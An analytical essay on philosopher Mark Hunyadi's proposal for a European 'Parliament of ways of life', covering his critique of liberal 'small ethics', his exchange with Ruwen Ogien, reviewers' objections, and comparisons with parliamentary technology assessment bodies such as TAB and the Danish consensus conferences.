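# Mark Hunyadi's proposal for a "Parliament of ways of life"

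## The problem Hunyadi set out to solve: ways of life that nobody chose

In 2015, the philosopher Mark Hunyadi proposed a European political institution called the Parliament of ways of life (*Parlement des modes de vie*), in which citizens would judge together the ways of living that technology and markets press on them. Nobody has founded it. Hunyadi made the proposal in a short book, *La tyrannie des modes de vie* ("The tyranny of ways of life"), and in an essay from the same year. He said much more about why he thought Europe needed such a body than about how it would work.

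Hunyadi teaches moral, social and political philosophy at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. According to *Mark Hunyadi*, a profile by the Geneva science and diplomacy foundation GESDA, he studied in Frankfurt with Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist of democracy and public discussion, and worked with him for two years before taking his doctorate in Geneva in 1995.

### Expectations rather than behaviour

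Hunyadi uses "way of life" (*mode de vie*) to mean the lasting expectations about behaviour that the system places on individuals and groups, whatever they themselves want, rather than how people live. De la Fuente (2015) quotes this definition from the book in *La tiranía de los modos de vida*, a review of the Spanish edition. Hunyadi defines the term similarly in his article *Les limites politiques de la philosophie sociale* (2015) and adds examples. People are expected to have a job, find their way in a world of computers and robots, behave as consumers even towards goods that lie outside the market, put everything into numbers, and see their dealings with one another in increasingly legal terms.

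In *Comment le libéralisme produit le paternalisme* ("How liberalism produces paternalism"), Hunyadi (2019) uses "way of life" to mean what people are supposed to do rather than what they do. A survey might find that people shop online, go south in summer and buy flat-pack furniture, but none of these habits is a way of life in this sense.

"The system" comes from Habermas, who divides society into the lifeworld and the system. In the lifeworld, people coordinate by talking and giving each other reasons. The system consists of the economy, the administration and technical development, and it operates without consulting people and regardless of their wishes. Hunyadi keeps the word, though he admits that people perceive the system as a whole and rather vaguely. He objects that Habermas studied only the expectations people have of one another, which they can question and perhaps agree on. The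 expectations in a way of life are "asymmetrical, unilateral and anonymous". In Hunyadi's example, staff appraisal spread through the working world and reached into employees' private lives, and they had nobody in particular to ask for a justification.

*La tiranía de los modos de vida* (Espluga Casademont, 2016), a Catalan review of the book, reports how Hunyadi distinguishes a way of life from related sociological terms. A social practice is something people regularly do, and one can describe it without asking what in the system shapes it. A social norm is a rule, whereas a way of life also includes the many obligations that have become everyday expectations. *Habitus*, a term of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, refers to the lasting dispositions that a society instils in its members. It explains how people absorb patterns of conduct, while Hunyadi wants to know how the system produces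 the demands they must meet in order to belong. A lifestyle (*style de vie*) is something a person chooses. Anyone may give up the car, take up slow food or live frugally without changing the general expectations.

### The robot vacuum cleaner

In *Le défi politique du posthumanisme* ("The political challenge of posthumanism"), an essay for the French monthly *Études*, Hunyadi (2015) illustrates the idea with a household robot that cleans the flat while its owner is away. He takes from Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technology, the view that tools belong to a system that shapes the people inside it and commits them to its norms and values. Most people would say the robot spares them a chore, and would probably add that tools are neither good nor bad in themselves, only in how people use them. Hunyadi knows of no thesis more false or more harmful than this claim that tools are neutral.

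Sweeping a floor is tedious, Hunyadi argues, but it is also one of the ways people stay in touch with surroundings that wear out and get dirty. If robots did all the housework, people would be cut off from a world they no longer inhabit, and would never have to hold out against wear, dirt and decay. Hannah Arendt's word for this holding out was "labour". Hunyadi is not praising chores, and he remarks that humanity has always found someone more dependent to do them. He also sees no bad intention in the robot's owner, because a machine can change how people relate to the world without anybody misusing it.

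The example of the cleaning robot supports less than Hunyadi claims. He extrapolates from one appliance to a home in which nobody ever cleans anything, but people might spend the free hour in the garden. He has no evidence about households that own the robot, and he says that the subject deserves empirical study and that he is offering philosophical reflection. He also mentions dependents only in passing and should have said more, since someone who has spent a working life cleaning for others may see the robot quite differently. The example still supports the narrower claim that a device can matter ethically even if it harms no one, and that it may come to matter only in combination with many others.

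Hunyadi calls the way these ways of life form "emergence", which he distinguishes from both planning and historical accident. An engineer builds a robot on purpose, a firm sells it, and a household buys it. None of them decides that society will live among robots, but the cumulative and converging effects of many such acts produce that result. Every purchase counts as tacit assent to a project nobody designed. People get used to one machine and then the next, and never face the choice as a whole. Robotics engineers presumably accept the resulting society, since they have given their careers to it, but nobody asked ordinary users whether they do.

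"Nobody wanted it" may be too strong, though. In *Un consensus*, Hunyadi (2017) credits Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft with plenty of imagination in bending people's lives to their industrial project, which suggests intent. In *Los modos de vida y la paradoja de la ética contemporánea*, Almazán Gómez (2017) brings up neoliberalism, which has changed ways of life enormously and which many people trace to the successful ideological campaign of a fairly small group. Emergence describes the overall result better than it describes the parts, some of which people brought about deliberately.

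### Ethics everywhere, and nobody to judge the whole

Ethics has more rules and offices than ever, and ethicists are involved at every stage of this process. When a new product comes to market, committees review privacy, user safety and research protocols. Every robot may pass these reviews, but Hunyadi finds that nobody has the competence or responsibility to judge what affects people most, such as whether a society full of robots, including robots that look after the old and the sick, is desirable. He calls the result an ethical paradox: individual rights are scrupulously respected while a world takes shape that is "perhaps ethically detestable".

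Hunyadi calls the ethics that all these bodies practise small ethics (*petite éthique*). It protects the rights and freedoms of individuals, and is roughly the ethics of human rights. He calls it small because it is always concerned with protecting persons and never with the course of the world. His model case is the European Union, which, in each morally sensitive field, adopts instruments that accompany a development without steering or evaluating it. He includes among these the texts on bioethics and robotics and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's law on personal data. He reads the regulation as addressing the harm that the digitisation of life may do to persons, but not whether so much digitisation is a good thing.

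The text of the regulation partly supports him. Its first article pairs the protection of natural persons with the free movement of personal data, and forbids restricting that movement within the Union on grounds of protection. But the regulation also requires organisations to collect no more data than they need for their purpose, even when collecting more would harm no one. This slows the development itself, though only slightly.

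Hunyadi also makes a harsher charge, that small ethics helps the system along. First, liberal ethics makes the question of the good a private matter, so that in public people may ask only whether someone's rights have been violated. Second, the committees give the whole system an ethical whitewashing by certifying one practice after another as harmless to individuals. He argues that the system sets up these committees to put itself beyond criticism. Espluga Casademont reports a gentler image from the book, in which ethics inspects the hamster wheel so that everyone can run in it without straining a calf, but the inspection leaves no room for questions about the wheel itself.

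Hunyadi has first-hand experience of such committees. GESDA lists him as a member of the ethics committee of the telecoms company Orange and of a joint committee of four French research institutes. Unfortunately, the 2017 essay argues only from what committees are for, and cites no case in which a committee's approval ended a public debate. One piece of evidence points the other way. In 2018 France's national ethics committee held a public consultation on bioethics under the heading "What world do we want for tomorrow?" In a talk at one of its workshops, *La bioéthique n'a pas l'éthique qu'elle mérite*, Hunyadi (2018) called the question excellent but said that it was on no ethics committee's agenda, although the national committee was plainly asking it. He then made a better argument: even if a committee did answer the question, nobody could translate the answer into law, because the law,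 too, recognizes only injuries to individuals.

### The case for minimal ethics

Some philosophers think ethics should cover less than it does. Ruwen Ogien (1949–2017), a French philosopher, defended what he called minimal ethics. As Jouan (2018) summarizes it in *La morale et ses limites*, people should be free to do what they like with themselves and their lives, so long as they do not deliberately and directly harm another actual person. On this view, any further rule is a local custom, which may explain why people disapprove of something but cannot show that it is wrong.

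Ogien (2008), in *Self-Other Asymmetry*, bases this on ordinary moral judgement. If Van Gogh had jumped on a passer-by and cut off the man's ear, people would call it immoral. They may call it crazy or irrational that he cut his own ear, but hardly immoral. Similarly, one can tell someone who spends every day on the couch with stupid television and chocolate cookies that sport would be better for him, but it sounds odd to tell him that he is behaving immorally. Ogien thinks this is because the man harms only himself.

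From this point of view, a public body that pronounces on how people live looks like a court that would judge the man on the couch. Ogien had reason to fear such courts because, he argued, talk of values and dignity regularly serves to override what people have agreed to. Jouan recalls a well-known example from 1995, when the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, gave legal force to one conception of human dignity in a case about dwarf-tossing, a spectacle in which the person thrown consents to take part. Ogien did not favour an unregulated market either. He wanted a society far more libertarian in its morals and far more egalitarian in its economy, though several contributors to the volume Jouan reviews doubt that a purely negative idea of freedom can support that economic equality.

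Hunyadi replied in 2019, two years after Ogien's death. He asks whether minimal ethics achieves its purpose of protecting the diversity of lifestyles, rather than trying to show that harming oneself is wrong. Individual rights include the freedom to do business, trade and innovate. The combined effect of people using these freedoms is that everyone lives with constant evaluation, general consumerism and digital technology in every part of life. Liberals protect the individual from the state, and Ogien adds protection from the neighbours' moralising. Hunyadi concludes that, because neither considers the combined effects of the freedoms they protect, they allow a paternalism of the system that is greater than any they prevent.

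Hunyadi grants that an expectation is not a causal determination, yet in the same essay he insists that nobody has the choice of withdrawing. Both can be true only if people can refuse but face serious consequences when they do. Almazán Gómez adds that liberal societies do not forbid anyone to live otherwise, but those who try risk isolation and exclusion, and economic and legal pressures make it almost impossible to get by without the market or the state. The consequences vary a great deal, however. Someone without means who refuses to work loses their livelihood, while refusing a smartphone brings a good deal of inconvenience and refusing a robot vacuum cleaner means sweeping the floor. Hunyadi's case that expectations are coercive is therefore strong for paid work and weak for the household machine he started from.

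The word "paternalism" is also a problem. Ogien, whom Hunyadi quotes, defines it as deciding what is good for people without regard to their opinion. This requires someone to decide, and if ways of life emerge, nobody does. A follower of Ogien could admit that people have lost options, deny that this is paternalism, and ask for another right, such as the right to deal with public offices on paper. It is also doubtful that individual rights drive the process as mechanically as Hunyadi supposes. His list includes the expectation that adults work for a living, which is far older than any ethics committee. China has adopted robots and digital payment very quickly with much weaker protection of the individual. Hunyadi's internal criticism does not depend on any of this, however, because anyone who wants non-interference for the sake of diverse lives has a reason to mind if lives grow alike from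 some other cause. Hunyadi asserts that lives have grown alike but does not measure whether they have.

### Why refusing is not enough

If many individual purchases can create a way of life, many individual refusals should be able to change one. Almazán Gómez finds support for this hope in the Greek-French philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who held that institutions are products of imagination that have become fixed, and that new meanings start with individuals before a society accepts them. Hunyadi does not share this hope. He differs here from writers with a similar diagnosis, such as Bernard Stiegler and Byung-Chul Han, who, as he reads them, propose a change of attitude in individuals or at most in communities.

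A person can refuse to buy a smartphone, live frugally or do without a computer. Hunyadi thinks such conduct may be morally heroic but calls it politically insignificant. He thinks no better of consumer boycotts, which he regards as individual action multiplied, though he does not discuss any particular boycott. In a passage of the book that De la Fuente quotes, he adds that these refusals confirm the hold of the expectations more than they contest it. His reason follows from the definition of a way of life. Someone who opts out has adopted a lifestyle, which is an exception for one person, and the expectation still weighs on everyone, including that person. To change the expectation itself, people would have to act together on the scale of the system that produces it, and Hunyadi writes that the tool for organising such action is an institution.

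## The proposal of 2015 and its restatement in 2017

Hunyadi discusses the Parliament of ways of life only in the last two pages or so of his ten-page *Études* essay. The rest is about robots and posthumanism, the movement to improve human beings by technical means and even to defeat death. He regards posthumanism as an extreme symptom of values that people already live by, and he does not ask anyone to ban it. He writes that the enemy is the thoughtlessness with which ways of life develop. He wants the Parliament to be the place where people think about ways of life as a whole.

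The proposal comes in the second part of the book, after Hunyadi rejects another remedy for the narrowness of small ethics, which is for philosophers to build a larger, unified theory from every existing moral system. According to Espluga Casademont, Hunyadi thinks this would make matters worse, because principles guide people only while people have some sense of what the principles are for, and a purer doctrine would be further removed from that sense. Hunyadi also argues that ethics, unlike religion, cannot survive as a private matter. He sees religion as concerned with the salvation of the individual soul, whereas ethics needs people to share commitments and act on them together. Many believers would reject this account of religion, and vegetarians have long kept up a shared ethic without a parliament. But vegetarians have not changed what everyone else expects to eat, and Hunyadi turns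 to politics because he wants to change general expectations.

### From purpose to powers

Hunyadi is most definite about the institution's purpose. In the essay, it is a place of common action where a common will can form, "oriented towards the world" rather than towards the individualist principles that ethics committees defend. It would help people redirect systems that now run by themselves. De la Fuente quotes a similar passage from the book, about a common way of acting by which people take back the ways of life that escape and imprison them. A few hundred citizens meeting over several weekends could work out what they want, but they would need legal power to make firms and ministries comply. Hunyadi does not define "common will". It could mean a majority, a consensus, or something like Rousseau's general will, which aims at the common interest and differs from the sum of private wishes.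 He mentions Rousseau only for the idea that people lift themselves out of nature by founding institutions.

Hunyadi suggests a European scale, "for example". Espluga Casademont describes a supranational body within the European Union. Europe only partly matches the scale of the system, since the companies Hunyadi names are all American. A European body could still set conditions for selling in Europe, a market these companies would be unlikely to give up.

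In the essay, Hunyadi leaves open who would sit in the parliament and how they would be chosen. Almazán Gómez, citing page 87 of the Spanish edition of the book, reports a much more definite plan: a virtual parliament in which the whole population could take part over the internet and make binding decisions about ways of life. If everybody takes part, there are no representatives to elect, yet Hunyadi treats their election as an open question in the essay, which dates from the same year. Perhaps he offers the virtual parliament in the book as one possibility among several. Only Almazán Gómez reports it; neither De la Fuente nor Espluga Casademont mentions it. Espluga Casademont does report that Hunyadi sees democratic potential in Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, but as another way out alongside the parliament.

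A parliament that met online would also add to the expectation that people find their way in a world of computers, which is one of Hunyadi's own examples of a way of life that nobody chose. Someone who had given up the smartphone and the computer would have to get one again to vote against that expectation.

Hunyadi doesn't say who would set the parliament's agenda, but he is clear about the kind of question he wants on it. Ethics has split into specialities, and Almazán Gómez reproduces a list from the book that runs from bioethics through the ethics of tourism to the ethics of hospitality in old people's homes. Hunyadi wants people to look across such fields. The machines in his essay include android soldiers and prison guards, software that selects job applicants, and Vital, a program to which a Hong Kong investment firm gave a vote on its board in 2014, according to *Le Figaro*. Different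 authorities deal with each of these, and the parliament would consider what sort of life they produce together.

However, a way of life is an expectation, and no parliament can repeal an expectation. It can only change the laws and budgets that make it hard to refuse. For example, it could vote for a basic income or a shorter working week and see whether this weakens the expectation that adults have a job. Unfortunately, Hunyadi does not discuss such measures, which would show what his parliament could do day to day.

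In the essay, Hunyadi asks what executive force the body would have but does not answer. Still, an institution that redirects systems must do more than advise. Near the end of the book, in a passage that De la Fuente quotes, Hunyadi complains that people let unwanted effects pile up for fear of restricting the freedom to do business, trade, carry out research and market the results. In 2019 he added that taking back control would need institutional arrangements that liberal individualism does not tolerate. Both remarks, and the word "binding" in Almazán Gómez's report, suggest a body that could restrict these freedoms. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognizes the freedom to conduct a business, so companies would soon challenge such restrictions in court.

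### "Anything will do"

Hunyadi anticipates several objections. Readers may question the choice of a parliament, and of a European one, and suspect another *usine à gaz*, a hopelessly complicated contraption. They may also ask whether its members would be politicians or people from civil society, how voters would elect them, whom they would represent, and what authority they would have, over whom and with what legitimacy. He replies *tout sera bon*, meaning that anything will do if it helps people act together and gives form to a common will. He says the institution only has to exist in some form for now, and people can always correct, redesign and rethink it later.

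This argument has some merit. The European Parliament began in 1952 as an assembly with very little power, made up of delegates from national parliaments, and voters did not elect it directly until 1979. If its founders had insisted on settling every question of representation first, they might never have started. But they founded it by a treaty that the parliaments of six countries ratified. The example therefore supports Hunyadi's case for redesigning an institution later, but not for founding one quickly.

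His answer also sets a condition, since he accepts only a form *that favours common action*, which an assembly of robot manufacturers presumably would not do. Someone therefore has to judge from the start which forms meet the condition, and this again raises the questions of who the members should be and how to select them. The first members will also have a say in later corrections, and may oppose any that would remove them. This should worry Hunyadi more than most, since he writes in the same essay that today's institutions entirely serve the reproduction of the system. He gives no reason why a new institution, with an EU budget and EU staff, would not do the same.

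### Founding it without waiting for agreement

Hunyadi thinks that existing democratic procedures will never produce a consensus in favour of such an institution, because the opposing forces and the system's inertia are too strong and individuals passively support the system that feeds them. He argues that the matter is urgent, so people should not be afraid to impose the institution by an act of will and, through struggle, to "jostle democratic time", his term for the slow pace of procedures, negotiations and compromises. The institution would come before the common will and help to produce it.

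Whether a body founded in this way can claim to speak for a common will is debatable, but two points count in Hunyadi's favour. First, if he is right that ways of life emerge without anyone choosing them, nobody consented to the present ones either, so the status quo has no better mandate. Second, democratic foundings are usually somewhat circular. Rousseau noticed that to found good institutions, a people would already have to be what those institutions would make it.

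His remark about passive support is more worrying. In another passage that De la Fuente quotes from the book, Hunyadi argues that the system wins people over by following their inclinations, adding to their comfort and playing on their fascination with technology. This is a plausible account of why people buy robots, but it also gives the founders a reason to discount anyone who says they like things as they are. If contentment counts as a symptom of the system's influence, public opposition can never show that people do not want the parliament. Ogien would have recognized this as paternalism in the sense he defined, this time with someone making the decisions.

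Hunyadi's reading of Habermas makes the shortcut harder to excuse. Habermas holds that people who disagree about the good can settle their conflict without repression only if each side takes the other's point of view into account. On abortion, this leads to rules both sides can live with, although opponents must tolerate a practice they deeply reject. In his essay on Habermas, Hunyadi does not dispute this standard, but he objects that it covers only conflicts that call for an impartial settlement. He compares Habermas to a doctor who treats a patient's headaches while the patient's whole body is falling apart. Hunyadi wants people to be able to redirect their ways of life towards what they themselves regard as a good social life. He is right that coexistence is harder to arrange here than in the abortion case, because an expectation affects everyone. But a decision to change it also affects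 everyone, which gives the people who lose the vote even more reason to ask for a fair procedure.

How quickly the parliament could be set up depends on its powers. A few cities or foundations could start a forum tomorrow without anybody's permission, publish its reasoning and see whether others take it up. Such a forum could propose a common will, which voters might later confirm or reject. Within the EU, a body that makes binding decisions for about 450 million people would need a change to the treaties, which every member state has to ratify. Ratification would take the slow democratic time that Hunyadi hopes to cut short, so a parliament with binding powers could hardly be set up quickly.

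### Robots in an old people's home

The care of the old best shows what the parliament might add. A committee reviewing a robot for an old people's home would usually ask whether it can drop a resident, who sees its camera images, and whether the resident has agreed to its use. Hunyadi asks instead whether people want a life spent dealing with programmed brains, and a society that abandons the old, children and the sick to machines because nobody has time for them.

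The words about time matter most because they turn a question about robots into one about working hours, carers' pay and how much relatives can manage. A committee that reviews a device does not have these topics on its agenda.

Hunyadi lays down no procedure, so any account of how the parliament would work is only an illustration. Its members might hear residents, relatives, care workers and manufacturers, and compare the cost of robots with the cost of more staff. They might then allow machines that lift people and refuse machines that only keep them company, or require a home that buys robots to keep the same number of staff hours. They might also welcome the robots. Hunyadi prejudges the matter somewhat by using the word "abandon", since a resident may prefer being washed by a machine to being washed by a stranger, and a nurse who no longer has to lift residents may have time to talk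 to them. Most members would probably be younger and healthier than the residents whose care they were deciding, which is one reason the choice of members matters.

An ethics committee could deal with part of this. If it took loneliness seriously as a harm, it could object to a care home where residents see only machines. But it would be judging one product in one setting, so it could not weigh what happens once every care home has robots, relatives have got used to visiting less, and local authorities no longer budget for night staff. A new institution would be worth having to weigh effects like these.

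### The restatement of 2017

Two years later Hunyadi returned to the idea in *Un consensus*, a four-page contribution to a French journal of applied ethics. The paper does not use the word "parliament" or mention the European scale, and refers only to a new institution that could create something common. Hunyadi again raises the questions of legitimacy and representation, but says that offering a ready-made plan would be presumptuous and arrogant, and that nobody would listen. In 2015 he had put off the design because founding the institution was urgent, whereas now he thinks it is not for him to supply one. He no longer calls on anyone to push past democratic procedures, and he admits that the programme faces difficulties of principle as well as practical ones.

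Instead he relies on institutional imagination, the ability to invent new political institutions, which he thinks people have largely neglected. He had already used the phrase in the book, where, as De la Fuente quotes it, he says institutional imagination is what Marx had least of. Hunyadi now adds that countless initiatives around the world are trying to use digital tools for political action, and that people should keep searching in this direction. He names none of them, although Barcelona had opened its online participation platform, Decidim, the year before. A philosopher may reasonably decline to draw up a constitution, but a few examples would have helped his readers imagine new institutions.

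He says more than before about what people might agree on. His example is a new consensus on the plurality of ways of life, in place of a single way of life dictated by an overpowerful industry. This fits oddly with his definition of a way of life as something everyone faces whether they like it or not. He probably means expectations loose enough for people to live differently without serious disadvantage. A parliament with this aim would mostly open up options, for instance by ensuring that people can still see a human carer or deal with an office on paper. Ogien, who wanted to protect the diversity of lifestyles, might have had few objections to that.

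In this essay, Hunyadi also disagrees with Stiegler, Han, the digital technology essayist Éric Sadin and the literary theorist Yves Citton about remedies. He writes that all four see people losing control of their lives to an industry that runs on algorithms, and he finds their analyses more complementary than opposed. But he thinks their remedies are too weak even when a whole community adopts them, as in Stiegler's work with Plaine Commune in Seine-Saint-Denis, north of Paris.

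The example of Plaine Commune does not suit Hunyadi very well. Plaine Commune is a public authority that groups several municipalities, and Stiegler wanted to try out a new kind of income there for people who contribute to the life of the area. That is institutional imagination on a small scale. Hunyadi can fairly object that a project in a few suburbs will not stop Google. But in 2015 he had himself asked people to invent, try and experiment, and it is easier to experiment in a district than across a continent.

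In *Democracy beyond liberalism*, a chapter of the collection *The Crisis Conundrum*, Hunyadi (2017) argues that civil society can find its democratic voice on essential matters, including ways of life, through an "institution of the common". This is his general term for a shared political body in which people form a common will about their world, and the Parliament of ways of life is one example. In 2015 he had declined to choose between politicians and members of civil society, but he now seems to favour civil society. He also writes that the individualist ethic can create a society that is fair but pathological. He may have in mind something like the old people's home, where the staff could respect every resident's rights equally and still leave them all to be looked after by machines.

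In *Un consensus* he finally suggests where to begin. People do not yet agree on what kind of institution they want, but he thinks they can at least agree that they do not want computer programmers to take control of their ways of life and, step by step, of the definition of humanity. He offers no evidence that people agree even on this, and in 2015 he had described most of them as passive supporters of the system. Those who do agree may have different reasons. A trade unionist who fears for jobs and a libertarian who fears for privacy would disagree as soon as someone proposed a law. A negative starting point is still more promising than an appeal to a common will that does not yet exist. People who cannot agree on how much of a nurse's work a robot should do might well agree that no one should grow old with only a machine for company.

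## Technology assessment and the first critics

When Hunyadi made his proposal, several European parliaments already had bodies that helped them judge new technology. Technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects, became a task for parliaments in the early 1970s, when the United States Congress created an office for it. Denmark followed in 1986 and Germany in 1990. If such bodies already ask whether people want the life that machines bring, Hunyadi's parliament would have little left to do.

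### An office for members of parliament

The German parliament, the Bundestag, relies on a small scientific office called TAB, which a research institute in Karlsruhe runs under contract. According to TAB's *Working method*, any committee or parliamentary group may propose a topic. TAB comments on whether researchers can study it. A group with one member from each party then picks the topics by consensus, and the responsible committee makes the formal decision. Members want far more studies than they get. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a 2012 overview from the European network of such offices, reports that in one round they suggested nearly 70 topics and TAB had room for 12.

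TAB's researchers then review the literature, commission outside experts and hold workshops. Companies, civil society groups and citizens often contribute, but only after members of parliament have settled the topic. The work ends in a report, which the committee may publish as a parliamentary paper. TAB (2026) counts eight full assessments and six shorter studies across 2024 and 2025.

Nobody has to act on TAB's reports. TAB finds its influence hard to trace because bills never cite their sources, so it looks at how often committees discuss its reports and how many new ones members request.

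The European Parliament has a similar panel, STOA. According to STOA's *Projects*, committees and individual members propose topics, the panel chooses among them, and outside contractors do most of the research. The main result is a set of policy options. Citizens who want STOA to study something have to persuade a member or a committee to propose it.

### Fourteen citizens and their questions

Denmark gave citizens a larger part. The Danish Board of Technology, an advisory body the state set up in 1986, developed the consensus conference, in which a small citizens' panel questions experts and writes its own verdict. According to the Board's *Consensus Conference*, it writes to, say, 1,000 randomly chosen adults and selects 14 volunteers who differ as much as possible in age, gender, education, occupation and home region. Over two weekends the panel studies the subject, draws up the questions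 for the conference and helps choose the experts.

The conference itself takes three days. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts answer the panel's questions. On the second morning, the panel and the audience question them further. The panel then withdraws to write a document in wording that everyone can accept, often working late into the evening. On the last day, it reads the document out. The experts may correct factual errors but not change the panel's opinions. The document then goes to members of parliament.

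Citizens set the questions, but within a topic that someone else has chosen. Heierbacher, in *The Danish Board of Technology*, a case study from around 2002, reports that the Board's governors collected well over 100 suggestions a year from politicians, organisations, businesses and citizens, and kept six or seven. Experts also have more influence over the discussions than the rules suggest. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, examined a Danish conference on environmental economics and found that expert authority is present throughout public participation too.

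Some conferences influenced policy. After the first, in 1987, the Danish parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. The Board also credits a conference with a ban on genetic testing by employers and insurers. Heierbacher, however, describes a 1992 ban on blood tests for job applicants and thinks the conference was only part of the reason for it. Such influence seems to have been rare. In a survey Heierbacher cites, three quarters of Danish members of parliament knew the method, but only 13% of those thought it sometimes led to parliamentary debates or initiatives.

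The Board also lost its official position. EPTA records that the state abolished it in 2012, when the act behind it lapsed, and that it continued as a private foundation, which has been called Democracy X since 2024. A purely advisory body depends on the patience of those it advises, which is a good reason for Hunyadi to want something stronger.

### Is risk the only question?

Hunyadi complains in the book that people consider technical action "only through the lenses of risk", a phrase De la Fuente quotes. Espluga Casademont uses robots to explain the complaint. The ethical literature about them is immense, but it is limited to the question "what would happen if...?", and this focus on responsible use leaves no room to ask what robots are for.

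In a passage that Almazán Gómez quotes, the American political theorist Langdon Winner makes a similar point, comparing those who assess technological "impacts" to people who get up after a bulldozer has flattened them and carefully measure its tracks. Almazán Gómez lists the failure of assessment committees to slow technical development as a case of ethical whitewashing.

The complaint is about half right when applied to TAB. TAB looks at opportunities as well as dangers, considers long-term social importance, and undertakes to disclose its value judgements. According to EPTA, one of its current projects is on the potential and risks of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. But potential and risks are both effects, and TAB leaves politicians to consider whether Germans want to live with such agents. EPTA also lists a Dutch project called "Does convenience serve people?",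 which is almost exactly what Hunyadi wanted to ask the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner.

The Danish conferences are harder for Hunyadi to dismiss. In 1996 the Danish Board of Technology asked fourteen consumers how to make consumption sustainable, which is about as close to a whole way of life as a single topic can get. According to the Board's *The Consumption and Environment of the Future*, they found it difficult for consumers alone to change what a society consumes, because manufacturers also influence this when they design products, as do politicians when they set taxes. They wanted any further growth to go into health, leisure, durability and quality instead of more goods. They also did not want another assessment: "We have sufficient knowledge to act even now!" Nearly twenty years later, Hunyadi makes much the same argument about the limits of individual choice, without mentioning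 the panel.

A teleworking conference the next year suits him better. Andersen and Hutters (1997) report in *Teleworking* that the Board began by expecting working from home to spread, and asked how Danes could have its advantages without its disadvantages. Several experts called a more flexible labour market inevitable. Five of the nine people who planned the conference also testified at it as experts, including managers from a telephone company and a computer firm.

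Besides risks, the thirteen lay members considered who would look after children outside office hours, whether villages would revive, and whether a growing number of freelancers would weaken the trade unions. They feared that flexible teleworkers would be stressed and left alone to reconcile work and family. They agreed with the experts on a limit of one to three days a week, but they accepted that the change was already under way and asked the research ministry for a handbook. Neither companies nor employers' organisations could rule out that firms would one day demand teleworking from new recruits. In Hunyadi's vocabulary, a lifestyle that people had chosen would then have become a way of life. The conference noticed this possibility eighteen years before his book, but had no means of acting on it.

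A European precedent took place only a few months before Hunyadi published. Jørgensen and Juul (2015) report in *Europe Wide Views on Sustainable Consumption* that on 25 October 2014, 1,035 citizens in eleven EU countries spent a day discussing consumption at tables of six to nine. The organisers observed that free markets treat consumption as a private matter and that governments hesitate to interfere with it, so they deliberately put policies aimed at private life on the agenda. Hunyadi accuses liberal ethics of never crossing this boundary into private life. Most participants accepted measures aimed at private consumption, but they preferred financial incentives and information to anything intrusive.

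However, the format was much narrower than the Danish one. The organisers wrote the twenty questions in advance, citizens voted on them, and the organisers then drew up the recommendations. When participants were asked about the citizen's most important role, 38% chose consumer, 30% collective action and only 10% politics. Hunyadi would see in this the habit he wants to break, of responding to a political problem with consumer choices. But the participants may have been realistic about a consultation that gave them no power.

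Hunyadi's complaint is therefore unfair if it means that nobody asks the wider questions. He has a stronger case about what happens to the answers. The Board held conferences on private cars in 1993, on consumption in 1996 and on teleworking in 1997. These subjects are connected in daily life, because where people work affects whether they need a car and what they can buy nearby. But each conference had a new panel, which started afresh and sent its document to a parliament that was free to ignore it. A standing institution could have considered the three subjects together, and one with binding powers could have acted on its conclusions. Without such powers, Hunyadi's parliament would differ from a good consensus conference mainly in being permanent.

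### Two reviewers of the book

Manuel de la Fuente, who reviewed the Spanish translation in the autumn of 2015, summarises the proposal sympathetically and raises no objection. He reads the book as a plea for the common good, at a time when new parties in Spain and elsewhere were calling for a change of system. He is much more critical of politicians, recalling that the leaders of the G20 countries met in Washington in 2008 to "refound capitalism" and that nothing came of it. In his view, the system survives because such appeals create an illusion of reform and weaken popular protest.

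He doesn't turn this suspicion on the Parliament of ways of life, though he easily could. A forum in which people debate robots at length while firms go on selling them could become the same kind of illusion. Hunyadi could prevent this only by giving the body real power, and he left open how much power it would have.

Eudald Espluga Casademont, writing in a Barcelona philosophy journal in 2016, calls the book an excellent critique of political liberalism and expects the concept of ways of life to be fruitful. But in an aside he describes the proposed parliament as one more bureaucratic outgrowth of the European Union, without explaining what is wrong with it.

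Hunyadi anticipated this jibe and replied that people could always redesign a clumsy institution later. He could add that firms operate across borders, so a body meant to influence them must do so too. Neither reply fully answers the worry about bureaucracy, because the European Parliament already has committees and members, with STOA to study technology for them, and another office that commissioned reports would be a bureaucratic outgrowth. Hunyadi would do better to point out that citizens don't choose the questions these bodies study. He seems to have wanted citizens to have that role. Espluga Casademont reports his wish that people move from *Homo faber*, the human being as toolmaker, to *Homo institutionalis*, the maker of institutions, which a civil servant in Brussels cannot do for them.

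### The common and the state

Almazán Gómez, a philosopher in Madrid, agrees with most of Hunyadi's diagnosis and wants a larger ethics that can judge ways of life. He also wants people to decide directly, democratically and collectively about technology and institutions. But he rejects the Parliament because he thinks Hunyadi dubiously equates the common (what people share and ought to decide together) with the state, and relies too heavily on institutional politics to change the course of impersonal processes.

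Hunyadi has a fair answer to the charge about the state, because his 2017 chapter presents the institution of the common as a voice for civil society. Almazán Gómez could rightly reply that enforcing binding decisions requires inspectors, courts and fines, all of which belong to states. But citizens can themselves write the rules that the state enforces, as they do in Swiss referendums.

The Mexican philosopher Jorge Linares wanted to keep technology assessment committees and make them radically more democratic. Almazán Gómez credits him with separating civil society from the state, but argues that he, like Hunyadi, trusts conventional political action too much. The Danish record partly supports this criticism. The Board ran what may be the best-known democratic form of technology assessment, and most members of parliament who knew the method saw little effect on their own work, although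 the conferences on gene technology did affect decisions.

The criticism rests on Castoriadis's view that institutions are hardened forms of the meanings a society shares. Almazán Gómez infers that a new parliament would change little unless people first stopped believing in the rationality of the market and the omnipotence of technology. He would also shrink economies and technical systems to a human scale, so that people could again take responsibility for what they do. Here he draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued that anyone can press the button that launches a nuclear bomb, but nobody can comprehend being responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths.

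Hunyadi puts things in the opposite order, since he expects the institution to help produce the common will. Ireland's 2004 ban on smoking in pubs offers some evidence for this. Many people still thought of a cigarette as part of an evening out, but the law changed that expectation fairly quickly, and support for the ban grew once people had lived with it. But the government justified the ban by the harm that smoke did to bar staff, which is a typical argument of small ethics. Decades of medical research also supported the ban, and no comparable research exists on whether a society should be full of robots.

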